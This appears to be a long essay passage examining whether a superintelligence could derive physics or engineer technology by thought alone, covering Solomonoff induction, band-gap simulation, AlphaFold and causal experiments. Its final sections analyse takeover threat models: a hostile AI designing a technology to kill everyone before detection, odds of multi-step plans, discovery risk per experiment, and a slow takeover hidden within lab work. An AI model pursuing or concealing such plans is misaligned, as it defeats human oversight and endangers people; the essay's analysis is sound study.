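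Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that a much better mind could learn far more from far less data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), he imagines a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to flicker, and over about six weeks they send 4.2 million bits that form a picture. After years of work, physicists have narrowed their theories of the picture to two. A second picture arrives ten years after the first, and its first 128 bits rule out one of the theories. By the fifth picture, the physicists know almost exactly what to expect.

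The senders turn out to be slow and rather stupid beings who run our universe on a computer. Humans persuade them to provide an internet connection, read their physics papers and order proteins from their laboratories, much as in the scenario that Kelly mocked a few months later. In this analogy, the humans represent an AI and the senders represent us.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using his evidence efficiently. He claims that an ideal superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curving of space and time, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

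The story also contains some evidence for the other side. A planet of geniuses could not choose between two theories in ten years of thought, until a couple of minutes of new data allowed them to. The humans also learned much of the aliens' physics from experiments the aliens had done.

### The ideal reasoner and its cost

Yudkowsky measures efficiency against Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program that is *L* bits long starts with a weight of about

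2^(−*L*)

so each extra bit of length halves the weight, and simple explanations start ahead. When data arrive, the reasoner discards every program that gets them wrong and predicts with the rest, in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the data so far are 1, 2, 4. "Keep doubling" predicts 8, and "add one, then two, then three" predicts 7. Both rules are short, so the reasoner keeps both. If the next number is 8, the second rule fails, but others still fit. For example, joining every pair of dots on a circle with straight lines divides it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 31 regions as the number of dots goes from one to six. The reasoner favours doubling because it is simpler, but the data can't distinguish these two rules until the sixth number.

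Yudkowsky accepts that data can support only so many conclusions. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down needs roughly 1,000 highly informative bits of data to become a leading candidate. An uncompressed webcam frame holds millions, so the number of bits does not rule out his claim. Yudkowsky complains that people who hear that a limit exists assume it must be close to what they can do themselves, and he is right that it need not be. However, most of the bits in a frame are redundant or record irrelevant details such as the colour of the peel. The hypothesis also has to describe the camera, the light and the apple, which probably takes many more bits than describing gravity.

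Solomonoff induction also ignores limits on computation. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs that are 1,000 bits long, and even the 300-bit programs outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them, so no computer could carry out the procedure exactly. It therefore sets an upper limit on what can be learned from data. A physical superintelligence would have to use shortcuts to find good theories, as physicists do, and could miss theories that the data support. Even if it found the right theory, working out the predictions could take a lot of computation.

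### Three frames of a falling apple

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames of video. Two frames of an apple that turns slightly suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and a third shows that things can speed up as they move. After that, each frame adds very little, and an AI that already has twenty frames of a steady fall learns almost nothing from the twenty-first.

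Three frames are also very few. They show how far the apple moved between the first and second frames and between the second and third, which is enough to calculate one acceleration. Checking that the acceleration stays constant takes a fourth frame.

Many laws would produce the same frames of a falling apple. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything equally, or the pull might depend on an unseen property like electric charge. Newton's explanation, that all masses attract one another, requires an object outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple. The frames also cannot show how gravity changes with distance, because the Earth's pull grows by only about three parts in ten million as an apple falls one metre.

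A video of two apples falling side by side might even seem to count against Newton, since they fall toward the ground and not toward each other. If each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is

*F* = *G* · *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. This is roughly ten times the figure in titotal's post, where he seems to have skipped the division. In ten seconds each apple would move about 13 times the width of an atom, rather than the one width he gives. Left alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, rather than his five days.

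Even with the correction, a webcam couldn't detect the gravitational attraction between the apples. At 30 frames a second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, in which each apple moves less than a thousandth of an atom's width toward the other. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times stronger than that attraction.

Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational pull between lead balls in 1798, but he needed special equipment to isolate it. He hung a rod with a small ball at each end from a thin wire, placed a lead ball of about 160 kilograms near each small one, and measured how far the rod turned. The pull was more than 50,000 times stronger than the pull between two apples, but he still needed an enclosure to keep out draughts. He then moved the heavy balls to the opposite side, which reversed their pull and left almost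 everything else unchanged.

Sometimes a different kind of observation can replace an experiment. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is, and its acceleration toward the Earth is about 3,600 times smaller. Since 60² is 3,600, this fits a force that weakens with the square of the distance. A force that weakened with the cube would make the Moon's acceleration 216,000 times smaller. A million more videos of apples would not have shown this, just as pressing the left button again would not help in Young's example of the box with two buttons.

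Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's takes even more unusual data, which a webcam pointed at an apple would not record. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's theory does not explain about 43 arcseconds of that turn per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. (titotal's post gives 38.) Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers could check only during an eclipse.

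### Considering a theory and confirming it

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders correctly point out that he said only that the AI would be considering general relativity, not that it would confirm it. titotal replies that a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations too, and that what matters is whether the AI could use what it had learned.

The defence also makes the claim much weaker. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner considers every theory that a computer can express before it sees any data at all. So the frames matter only if they make general relativity more likely compared with its rivals. By Bayes's rule, the odds after seeing the frames are

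odds before × (probability of the frames under Einstein / probability of the frames under Newton)

The two theories' predictions for the three frames agree to far more decimal places than the camera can record. The fraction is therefore one, and the frames don't change the odds, which were based on simplicity. If the AI thought Newton's theory was a thousand times more likely before the apple fell, it still does afterwards.

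An AI might give general relativity a higher prior probability than people expect, because curved geometry may look simple to a mind that has explored all of mathematics. But the theory looked natural to Einstein partly because he already knew about electromagnetism and the behaviour of light, and an AI that had seen only three frames of video would know about neither.

A more important reply is that no real AI would be limited to three frames. It would have read what physicists have published, including Cavendish's measurements and centuries of astronomy. titotal agrees that a real AI would be far less constrained, but he maintains that some deductions need observations that no amount of intelligence can supply. His argument refutes the apple example but does not settle how much more a superintelligence could learn from the whole scientific record.

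### What Einstein had in hand

General relativity is one of the best examples of how much a thinker can do with old data. Tom Zahavy of DeepMind points out in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that Newton's theory was in no trouble when Einstein began looking for a replacement in 1907. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, since similar reasoning about Uranus's orbit had led them to Neptune in 1846.

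Einstein started from a conflict between theories. Newton's gravity acted instantly across empty space, whereas the newer theory of electromagnetism described fields that take time to spread. He also imagined that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. By 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come very close to the right equations, but they rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law in ordinary conditions. This mistake delayed Einstein by two years. In November 1915 he showed that his new theory of gravity explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

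This history supports Yudkowsky more than the apple example does. Einstein was missing an idea, and a better reasoner might have had it sooner and avoided the two-year detour. But Einstein could draw on precise measurements of falling bodies and the speed of light, which other people had spent decades making.

Zahavy instead argues that discovery is more than compression. Many researchers equate the two, treating discovery as the search for a short rule that summarises a lot of data. But Newton's predictions had so little error that a machine that only compressed data would have had no reason to rethink space and time, and might have just added the hypothetical planet Vulcan. Zahavy thinks that language models can find patterns and derive consequences, but cannot jump to new basic assumptions because they have no physical experience to imagine with. He proposes training AI in simulated worlds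 where it can act. The history is a good argument that compression does not fully explain discovery, but it is weaker evidence about language models, since Zahavy did not test whether one could make such a jump.

### Models trained only on old texts

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

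According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date does not reliably remove its knowledge of what came after. Researchers have therefore begun to train models from scratch on old documents. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. General relativity was already well known by then, so it can't be used as a test, but the model could be tested on later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines or the 1942 patent for photocopying.

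So far the results are modest. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on old texts a few examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models solved only very simple problems, and performance improved slowly with model size. In the best case, talkie, a model that had never read about digital computers, saw a program that moves every letter five places along the alphabet and wrote one that moves them back by changing a plus sign to a minus. It had worked out how to reverse a program, though this is a long way from a scientific discovery.

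These tests can mislead in both directions. A model might succeed because later facts got into its training data through wrongly dated documents or modern footnotes. For example, talkie had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for this that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers measure how surprising each event is to a model and ask it questions about the events. If it can answer questions about events after its cutoff date, later information has leaked in.

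A model's failure to discover relativity is also weak evidence that the old texts contained too little information to discover it, because the models are small and the texts are badly scanned. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

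### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

When researchers simulate data, they can be sure the law is there to find. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the next position of each planet in 10 million simulated solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws. The model used the same kind of neural network as language models. Its predictions scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

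Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. They gave it the true force on each planet in our solar system at 1 per cent of the points along the planet's path, and trained it further to predict the rest. A few examples should have been enough if the model had been using Newton's law, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong.

The researchers also repeated the test on thousands of simulated systems and searched for the formula that best fit the model's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was the cosine of a cosine. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its predictions found the correct law all five times.

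The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path does not reveal that mass, because a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same path around a star. The model could not have worked out the force from the path alone, so Vafa and colleagues gave it two true forces from each test system. After that, only the distance to the star changed, and the model still failed.

The researchers also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received the positions of the bodies in a solar system and 10 of the 450 force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, but they did not apply it to this problem.

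In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified much of what had gone wrong. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, with nothing to indicate that label 3,500 lies next to label 3,501. It had to learn from examples how the labels were arranged in space, and it learned this badly. Liu and colleagues represented the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added small errors to the training data so that the model would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

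Then they varied how many past positions the model received. With 100, its internal calculations represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. Similarly, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses without explaining them. With only the last two positions, the model represented the force almost perfectly. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all that is needed to apply Newton's laws.

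The orbits therefore contained enough information, and the first model failed to use it. But Liu and colleagues chose the two-position limit because they already knew how Newton's laws work. They also found the force inside the model because they knew to look for it. The model did not write down an equation. A researcher facing an unknown law would not know which limit to choose or what to look for inside the model.

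Training for accurate prediction did not favour the deeper theory. The model that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one that computed forces, because it was less sensitive to small errors. But Newton's laws also apply to new situations, such as a rocket firing its engine, when an ellipse fitted to the rocket's past path no longer predicts its motion.

### Why watching may not settle cause and effect

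In other cases the data do not contain the answer, however well anyone analyses them. Suppose a survey of 100 people finds the following.

| | Sleep badly | Sleep well |
|---|---|---|
| Drink coffee | 40 | 10 |
| Don't drink coffee | 10 | 40 |

Suppose a survey finds that 40 per cent of people drink coffee and sleep badly, 40 per cent do neither, 10 per cent only drink coffee and 10 per cent only sleep badly. Coffee might ruin sleep, so that 80 per cent of coffee drinkers sleep badly but only 20 per cent of other people do. Or tired people might turn to coffee, so that 80 per cent of bad sleepers drink it but only 20 per cent of good sleepers do. Stress might also cause both the bad sleep and the coffee drinking. All three explanations fit the survey results equally well. Surveying a million people would make the percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

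An intervention can distinguish between the explanations. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide who drinks coffee, the first explanation predicts that 80 per cent of the coffee group and 20 per cent of the others will sleep badly. The other two predict 50 per cent in both groups.

With more variables, observation can sometimes reveal which way causation runs. In cars generally, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated, but among cars that won't start, those with a full tank are more likely to have a flat battery than those with an empty one. This pattern shows that the two faults lead to the failure and not the other way round. The clue disappears if either fault also influences the other. When every variable is directly connected to every other, observation can't reveal any of the directions. With eight such variables, 40,320 different causal diagrams (drawings with an arrow from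 each cause to its effect) fit the data equally well.

A good analyst can also find interventions that other people made for their own reasons. In 1852 one of two companies that supplied water to the same districts of south London moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage. When cholera returned, the doctor John Snow counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the company that had not moved its intake and 37 per 10,000 for the one that had. An AI that had read every archive might find many such interventions, but only ones that someone happened to make and record.

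### How many interventions are enough?

When watching is not enough, intelligence can still reduce the number of experiments. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many it takes to find every causal link among *N* variables. In each experiment, a researcher sets some variables at random, which cuts them off from their usual causes, and watches the rest. If she can randomise only one variable at a time, she may need *N* − 1 experiments. If she can randomise as many as she likes, she needs at most about

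log₂ *N* + 1

For eight variables, this means four experiments instead of seven. She can plan them by numbering the variables from 0 to 7 in binary (000 to 111). The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1.

| Experiment | Variables set at random |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
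| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 4 | none |

Any two different numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables there is an experiment that randomises one and not the other. Variables 2 and 3, for example, differ only in the last digit. Experiment 3 randomises variable 3 and leaves variable 2 alone. If variable 2 responds, after allowing for the other variables, then variable 3 affects it. If it doesn't, either variable 2 affects variable 3 or they have no direct link. Experiment 1 randomises neither, so it shows whether they are directly linked.

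The first three experiments all randomise variable 7, so they can show what it affects but not what affects it. To find that out, the researcher needs a fourth experiment, in which they observe the variables without changing any of them.

The reduction grows quickly with the number of variables. With 1,024, she needs 11 experiments instead of 1,023. But if she can randomise only a few variables at once, she loses much of this advantage. With eight variables and at most two randomised at a time, she may need five experiments.

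Eberhardt and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, every strategy needs at least log₂ *N* + 1 experiments when *N* is a power of two. This limit holds however intelligent the experimenter is, because it depends on what the experiments can reveal. Diagrams with few links often require fewer experiments, since observation alone may settle many of the directions.

The calculation assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, an unbiased sample, and enough data from each experiment to show exactly which variables are related. Living cells are full of feedback loops, and a biologist rarely knows that she has measured everything that matters, so the four experiments may leave some links unresolved, however well she chooses them.

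## How far can simulation replace experiment?

A researcher can know the laws that govern an experiment and still be unable to calculate its result. Physicists have had the Schrödinger equation, which describes the electrons in ordinary matter, since 1926. In principle it determines the colour of a dye, the strength of a steel and the speed of a chemical reaction, but nobody can solve it exactly for more than a handful of electrons. In a follow-up to his essay on the falling apple, titotal used this limitation to argue that even a superintelligence that knew all of physics would need laboratory experiments.

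### Why knowing the equation is not enough

Electrons repel one another, so the likely position of each one depends on the positions of all the others. A full description needs a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. Suppose a physicist marks ten positions along each of the three dimensions, which gives 1,000 possible places. One electron then needs a table of 1,000 numbers, two electrons need a million, and *N* electrons need

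10^(3*N*)

Salt has 28 electrons for each pair of sodium and chlorine atoms. A table of the wavefunction for one pair, with ten grid points for each of an electron's three coordinates, would have 10⁸⁴ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each additional electron makes the table a thousand times larger, so a computer with a thousand times as much memory could handle only one more electron.

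Physicists and chemists mostly use a shortcut called density functional theory. It replaces the huge table with a map of how crowded the electrons are at each point, which takes 1,000 numbers here, however many electrons there are. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of one term, which covers the subtler interactions among electrons (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*). Users therefore choose from hundreds of approximations to it. The simplest treats the electrons near each point as if they were spread evenly through space.

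titotal's example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It decides the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. The soup approximation typically gives about half the true value. A more accurate method, called GW, allows for the way other electrons rearrange themselves around each one. The cost of the cheap method grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the cost of standard GW with the fourth power. titotal supposed that the cheap method takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, and that GW takes *N* times as long.

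| Electrons | Cheap method (*N*³) | GW (*N*⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the most thorough version of GW he discussed gave band gaps that were wrong by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. He concluded that no current method could guarantee the band gap of an arbitrary material to within 1 per cent. He added that there is a hard mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a finite time, and that an AI could not overcome this limit by reasoning.

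There may well be such a limit, but the table does not show where it is, because its times apply to only one method. In *Swift GW beyond 10,000 electrons using fractured stochastic orbitals* (2018), Vlček, Li and colleagues estimated the GW answer by random sampling, much as a pollster questions a sample of voters. The computing time grew only in proportion to the number of electrons. They handled more than 10,000 electrons in under 2,000 core-hours. That would be less than 16 hours on titotal's 128 cores, compared with 19,000 years in his table. In *StochasticGW-GPU* (2026), Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues calculated energies for a silicon cluster with 35,144 electrons in minutes, on about 1,000 graphics chips.

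Both groups used "one-shot" GW, without the repeated refinement behind titotal's accuracy figures. Each run also gives the energy of only one electron state, and calculating a band gap requires two. The sampling removed most of the computation from a large calculation, but it did not make GW more accurate.

### How accurate are the best calculations?

Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025) compared calculated band gaps with measured ones in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*. The two best density functional methods were off by about 0.5 electronvolts on average; for comparison, silicon's band gap is about 1.1. The best form of GW, a many-body method, was off by about 0.3, but it took so much computation that they tried it only on crystals whose repeating unit has six atoms or fewer. It produced a reliable figure for 101 of 171 such crystals. The whole project used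 several million processor-hours.

For diamond, the best form of GW gave a band gap of 5.64 electronvolts, against a measured 5.5. This error is far smaller than the 8 per cent that titotal reported, but mostly by luck. The calculation ignores the vibration of the atoms, which lowers diamond's gap by about 0.4 electronvolts, so the result should be too high, but the method's own bias makes it too low by almost as much. A physicist without the measured value would not know that the two errors had cancelled.

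Sometimes the calculation was better than the measurement. An experiment on beryllium selenide had given a band gap of 5.5 electronvolts, whereas the calculation gave about 4.0. A later experiment found 3.8, and the earlier experimenters had probably measured a second, larger gap in the same material. In other cases the two disagreed because they described different things. A calculation for a perfect crystal of copper sulphide shows no gap, but real, disordered samples have one of 1.1 or 1.2 electronvolts. titotal similarly argues that even someone who could solve the Schrödinger equation exactly could not give the band gap of a particular lump of silicon without measuring its impurities, temperature and pressure.

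### When is an approximate answer good enough?

Critics of AI forecasts sometimes generalise titotal's argument, saying that many important problems become so much harder as they grow that even a far better mind could solve only slightly larger ones. Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that results about how hard problems are usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. A solver can accept a small chance of error, use a method specialised for the typical case, settle for a near-perfect answer, or replace the problem with an easier one. Some of these results also rest on unproved conjectures that may be false.

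His best example is the delivery driver's problem of finding the shortest round trip. Although nobody could check every route, mathematicians have found the shortest one for a set of 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a route through 1.9 million cities around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible.

A route 0.05 per cent too long costs the driver almost nothing, but small errors can matter much more in chemistry. A reaction has to get over an energy barrier *E*, and its speed is proportional to

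e^(−*E*/*RT*)

where *RT* is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. If a calculation puts the barrier 1 kilocalorie per mole too low, the predicted reaction is about five times too fast. If it is 2.8 too low, the reaction is more than a hundred times too fast. The route planner also knows how good her answer is, because mathematicians can calculate a length that no tour could beat. A chemist seldom has such a guarantee, and she has to test her approximation against a better calculation or a measurement.

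Rough answers are most useful for deciding what to test, which titotal describes as one of the main uses of his field. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 possible materials are suitable, and that a rough simulation keeps 90 per cent of the good ones and wrongly keeps 10 per cent of the bad ones. That leaves 9 good materials and 999 bad ones. A second simulation with the same error rates, but independent errors, reduces these to about 8 good and 100 bad. The laboratory then has to make about 108 materials instead of 10,000.

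Simulation has replaced about 99 per cent of the experiments in this example, but the remaining experiments are still needed to find out which materials work. Most of the candidates that pass the simulations fail in the laboratory. Luise and colleagues report that, in practice too, computer screening often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail. If the two simulations make the same mistakes, the second removes few of the bad candidates that the first let through.

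### Simulators that learn

Machine learning has improved the accuracy and speed of these calculations. Luise and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala to supply the unknown term in density functional theory. They used about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all of which came from calculations that take too much computation for everyday use. On a standard set of 55 chemistry tests, Skala's average error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, against 3.2 for the best of the established methods they compared. Skala also needs less computation than those methods, because the amount it needs grows only with the cube of the system's size.

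Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole before they trust a calculation in place of a measurement. Skala's error on the energy needed to pull small molecules apart was 1.23 across 200 molecules, but it met that standard, at 0.92, on the 183 that resembled its training data. Its average errors on tests of energy barriers ranged from 0.3 to 1.8, so its predicted reaction speeds would typically be wrong by a factor of about two to twenty. Its accuracy improved as the researchers added more varied data, so it may improve further.

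titotal had expected machine learning to speed up density functional theory without making it more accurate, though he allowed that a better version of the unknown term might change that. Skala is such a version. It learned from better calculations and not directly from experiments, although chemists had checked the expensive methods against measurements.

A learned force field goes further and leaves out the electrons. Researchers train a network on density functional calculations until it can predict the total energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions alone. They can then simulate far more atoms for far longer than with the original calculations. *Radial Kernel Attention for Global Feature Exchange* (2026) describes a learned force field for polymers, the long molecules that make up plastics. On about 200,000 test structures, its energies differed from the reference calculations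 by an average of 0.12 millielectronvolts per atom, about a two-hundredth of the typical thermal energy at room temperature.

Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026), in *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, note that a general-purpose force field often differs less from the reference method used to generate its training data than that method differs from experiment. Further progress therefore depends as much on better training data as on better AI.

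*UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) measured the remaining error directly by testing force fields against laboratory data on about 1,500 minerals. Two models with very large training sets, UMA and MACE-OMAT, completed every simulation, but their densities were wrong by 5.3 and 6.9 per cent on average, where 2 to 3 per cent is acceptable. They did much worse on stiffness, and UMA's values for resistance to stretching were wrong by 79 per cent on average. Some of the other models broke down in most of their simulations, and the usual accuracy scores were poor predictors of which runs would fail.

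Minerals are a hard test because many contain a dozen or more elements in a disordered arrangement. The results still show why a low error against other calculations can mislead. A network that copies its reference method perfectly also copies that method's mistakes, and more thought about the same calculations will not reveal them. Force fields may be best used to find an approximate structure that a slower quantum calculation then refines. According to Behler and colleagues, this can cut the computation by up to 90 per cent, with no loss of accuracy compared with the quantum method alone.

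### What AlphaFold learned from

Protein folding was for years a favourite example of a problem computers could not solve. It was one of the first things the AI accomplished in Kelly's imagined scenario. The writer Ramez Naam, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, listed some cases of it among exponentially hard problems, and Yudkowsky recalled critics asking whether even a superintelligence could do it without planet-sized computers.

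There was reason to doubt that computers could predict a protein's folded shape. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Simulating the folding is also hard, because an accurate simulation has to advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. A protein that folds in a thousandth of a second would need a trillion steps.

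DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 avoided both the search and the simulation. In a blind contest in 2020, it predicted the shapes of proteins with a typical error of about the width of an atom. It was trained on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive started in 1971. Biologists had worked out most of those structures by firing X-rays at protein crystals, and a single structure could take months or years.

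AlphaFold also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes together with a matching mutation in the other, because a protein that no longer folds tends to disappear. The sequences of living things are in effect records of an experiment that evolution has run for billions of years. AlphaFold therefore used an enormous stock of old experiments to predict the results of new ones.

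AlphaFold's success supports both sides of the dispute over thinkism. Kelly's side can say that it depended on half a century of laboratory work. But the other teams in the 2020 contest could use the same archive, and the runner-up's typical error was about three times as large. DeepMind had more computing power than most of them, but much of the difference came from a better method, as believers in high returns to intelligence would predict. AlphaFold's success also supports Branwen's point about worst cases. Finding the best fold for an arbitrary chain may be as hard as the critics feared, but natural selection has favoured chains that fold reliably, and those are the ones biologists care about.

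Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, listed what AlphaFold could not do. It gave one stable shape for each protein, although proteins change shape as they work. It could not predict how several proteins fit together, and it left out the metals and small molecules that many of them need. AlphaFold 3 addressed much of the last two limits in 2024, but it still mostly predicts a single shape. AlphaFold also does not predict the path by which a protein folds, how fast an enzyme works, or whether a drug that fits the protein will help a patient. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives.

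Whether other sciences can repeat AlphaFold's success depends partly on whether they have a similar archive of data. Weather forecasters have forty years of global maps. Chemists have fewer measurements but can substitute calculated values. No such archive exists for a kind of machine that has never been built, and a network trained on calculated estimates of its behavior could be badly wrong without anyone noticing until a part failed.

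### Simulated cells

Simulations of the cell, Kelly's own example, are much less advanced. In 2012 researchers at Stanford built a model of a whole bacterium with 525 genes, using figures from more than 900 publications. By 2026 a group at the University of Illinois had simulated the full life cycle of an even simpler cell, a laboratory-made bacterium with fewer than 500 genes, in three dimensions from birth to division. The simulation reproduced several measurements, such as how long the cell takes to divide. Each run took days of computing to cover a cycle that the real cell completes in under two hours.

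The simulation ran slower than the cell it imitated, whereas people usually hope that simulation will be faster. Its makers also supplied it with measured reaction rates and left out individual atoms, so it was far from a first-principles calculation. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes and tens of thousands of times the volume of the simulated cell. Nobody has measured the reaction rates of many of its parts, so a faster computer alone would not be enough to simulate it.

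Other researchers hope to do for cells what AlphaFold did for proteins, instead of simulating them piece by piece. They train neural networks on the gene activity of millions of cells, then use the networks to predict what will happen if a gene is switched off. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that seven such networks did no better than very simple rules, such as assuming that the effect of switching off two genes is the sum of their separate effects.

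This could change quickly, as it did for proteins. But most of the available data come from observing cells rather than intervening in them, and observational data often cannot separate causes from effects. A network may need data from many laboratory experiments that deliberately change cells before it can predict the result of a new change.

### Plans that have to work the first time

The dispute over simulation matters most for scenarios in which an AI turns against people and wins at once. In 2022 Yudkowsky described one such scenario as a lower bound on what a hostile superintelligence could do. The AI would design a new technology by reasoning alone, get unsuspecting people to make the first stage, and use the technology to kill everyone before anyone knew there was a conflict. He claimed that a clever enough AI could do at least this well, not that it would choose this plan.

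Sokolsky objected that the plan assumes success without trial and error. Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists had read the virus's genes, though testing it in people took much longer. But the company was building on decades of work. It took 36 years to get from the first synthetic messenger RNA to a mass-produced vaccine, and 27 from the Wright brothers' first efforts to a mass-produced aeroplane. An AI developing a wholly new technology would be closer to the Wright brothers' position than to Moderna's. Sokolsky therefore expected an AI to need at least 30 years, however clever it was, before it could do without human hands.

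The history supports a delay but not that figure. As one reader replied to Sokolsky, some of these intervals include long periods when hardly anyone was working on the problem. An AI would also start with everything people have published and could put a great deal of effort into one project. The 30 years reflect the money, interest and tools people had, so they are weak evidence of the shortest possible time.

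titotal divided Yudkowsky's scenario into five steps and asked whether an AI could get each one right within the first few tries, with almost no experiments. He thought that persuading people to help would be easy, but that several of the technical steps would be beyond any practical calculation. He put the chance that at least one step would fail this test above 99 per cent. These are guesses, as he admits, and he does not claim that an AI could never take over by other means.

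Even with less pessimistic odds than his, a plan with many uncertain steps is likely to fail. If each of five steps has a 50 per cent chance of working, the whole plan works about 3 per cent of the time. If the planner can correct failures along the way, trying each step up to three times, each step succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time and the whole plan about half the time.

titotal argues that trials cost a plotter in three ways. They take time, because someone has to rent a building, hire staff and ship samples. They bring mistakes, some of which the plotter cannot undo. And each one is a chance for people to notice. If every trial carries a 2 per cent risk of discovery, a plan that needs 50 trials has a 64 per cent chance of coming to light. This is why titotal thinks that watching for unexplained experiments could be an important safety measure, and it is a point in his favour even if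 he is wrong about which steps are impossible to calculate.

Several replies weaken the objection without refuting it. One reader of Sokolsky's essay pointed out that a designer need not predict everything, because she can build from parts whose behaviour is easy to predict, even if the result is larger or clumsier than necessary. Engineers do this when they build a bridge from standard steel beams with a wide safety margin. It works because other engineers have already tested the beams. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, but only after years of testing its parts and a rehearsal in lunar orbit. A designer working with wholly new parts has no such test results to rely on.

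Others replied that ruling out one route does not rule out all of them. titotal had described an AI trying to work out a man's password from a week of conversation. If the password is the name of his first cat, and a stranger named the cat, the conversation doesn't contain the answer. His readers said that a real AI would look for a flaw in the computer instead, and titotal agreed that this would be smarter. But he did not accept that a superintelligence must always have some other way. If someone claimed that an AI could kill everyone within a minute of being switched on, he wrote, a detailed refutation should count for something, and "it would figure something else out" does not answer it.

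Both sides are partly right. Refuting one plan is little evidence against plans that nobody has thought of, and a general faith in cleverness is no evidence that a workable plan exists. Doubts about Yudkowsky's scenario count against his confidence, because he offered it as a minimum for what a powerful AI could do, and the true minimum may be lower. They count much less against the danger in general, since an AI would not have to succeed in secret or on the first try.

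Sokolsky expects a slower version of the same disaster, in which people let an AI run their factories and laboratories for decades because it does the work well. Such an AI would have much less trouble avoiding discovery, because its experiments would be part of its job and the people paying for them would be looking at the results they had asked for.

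## How much do slow experiments hold back progress?

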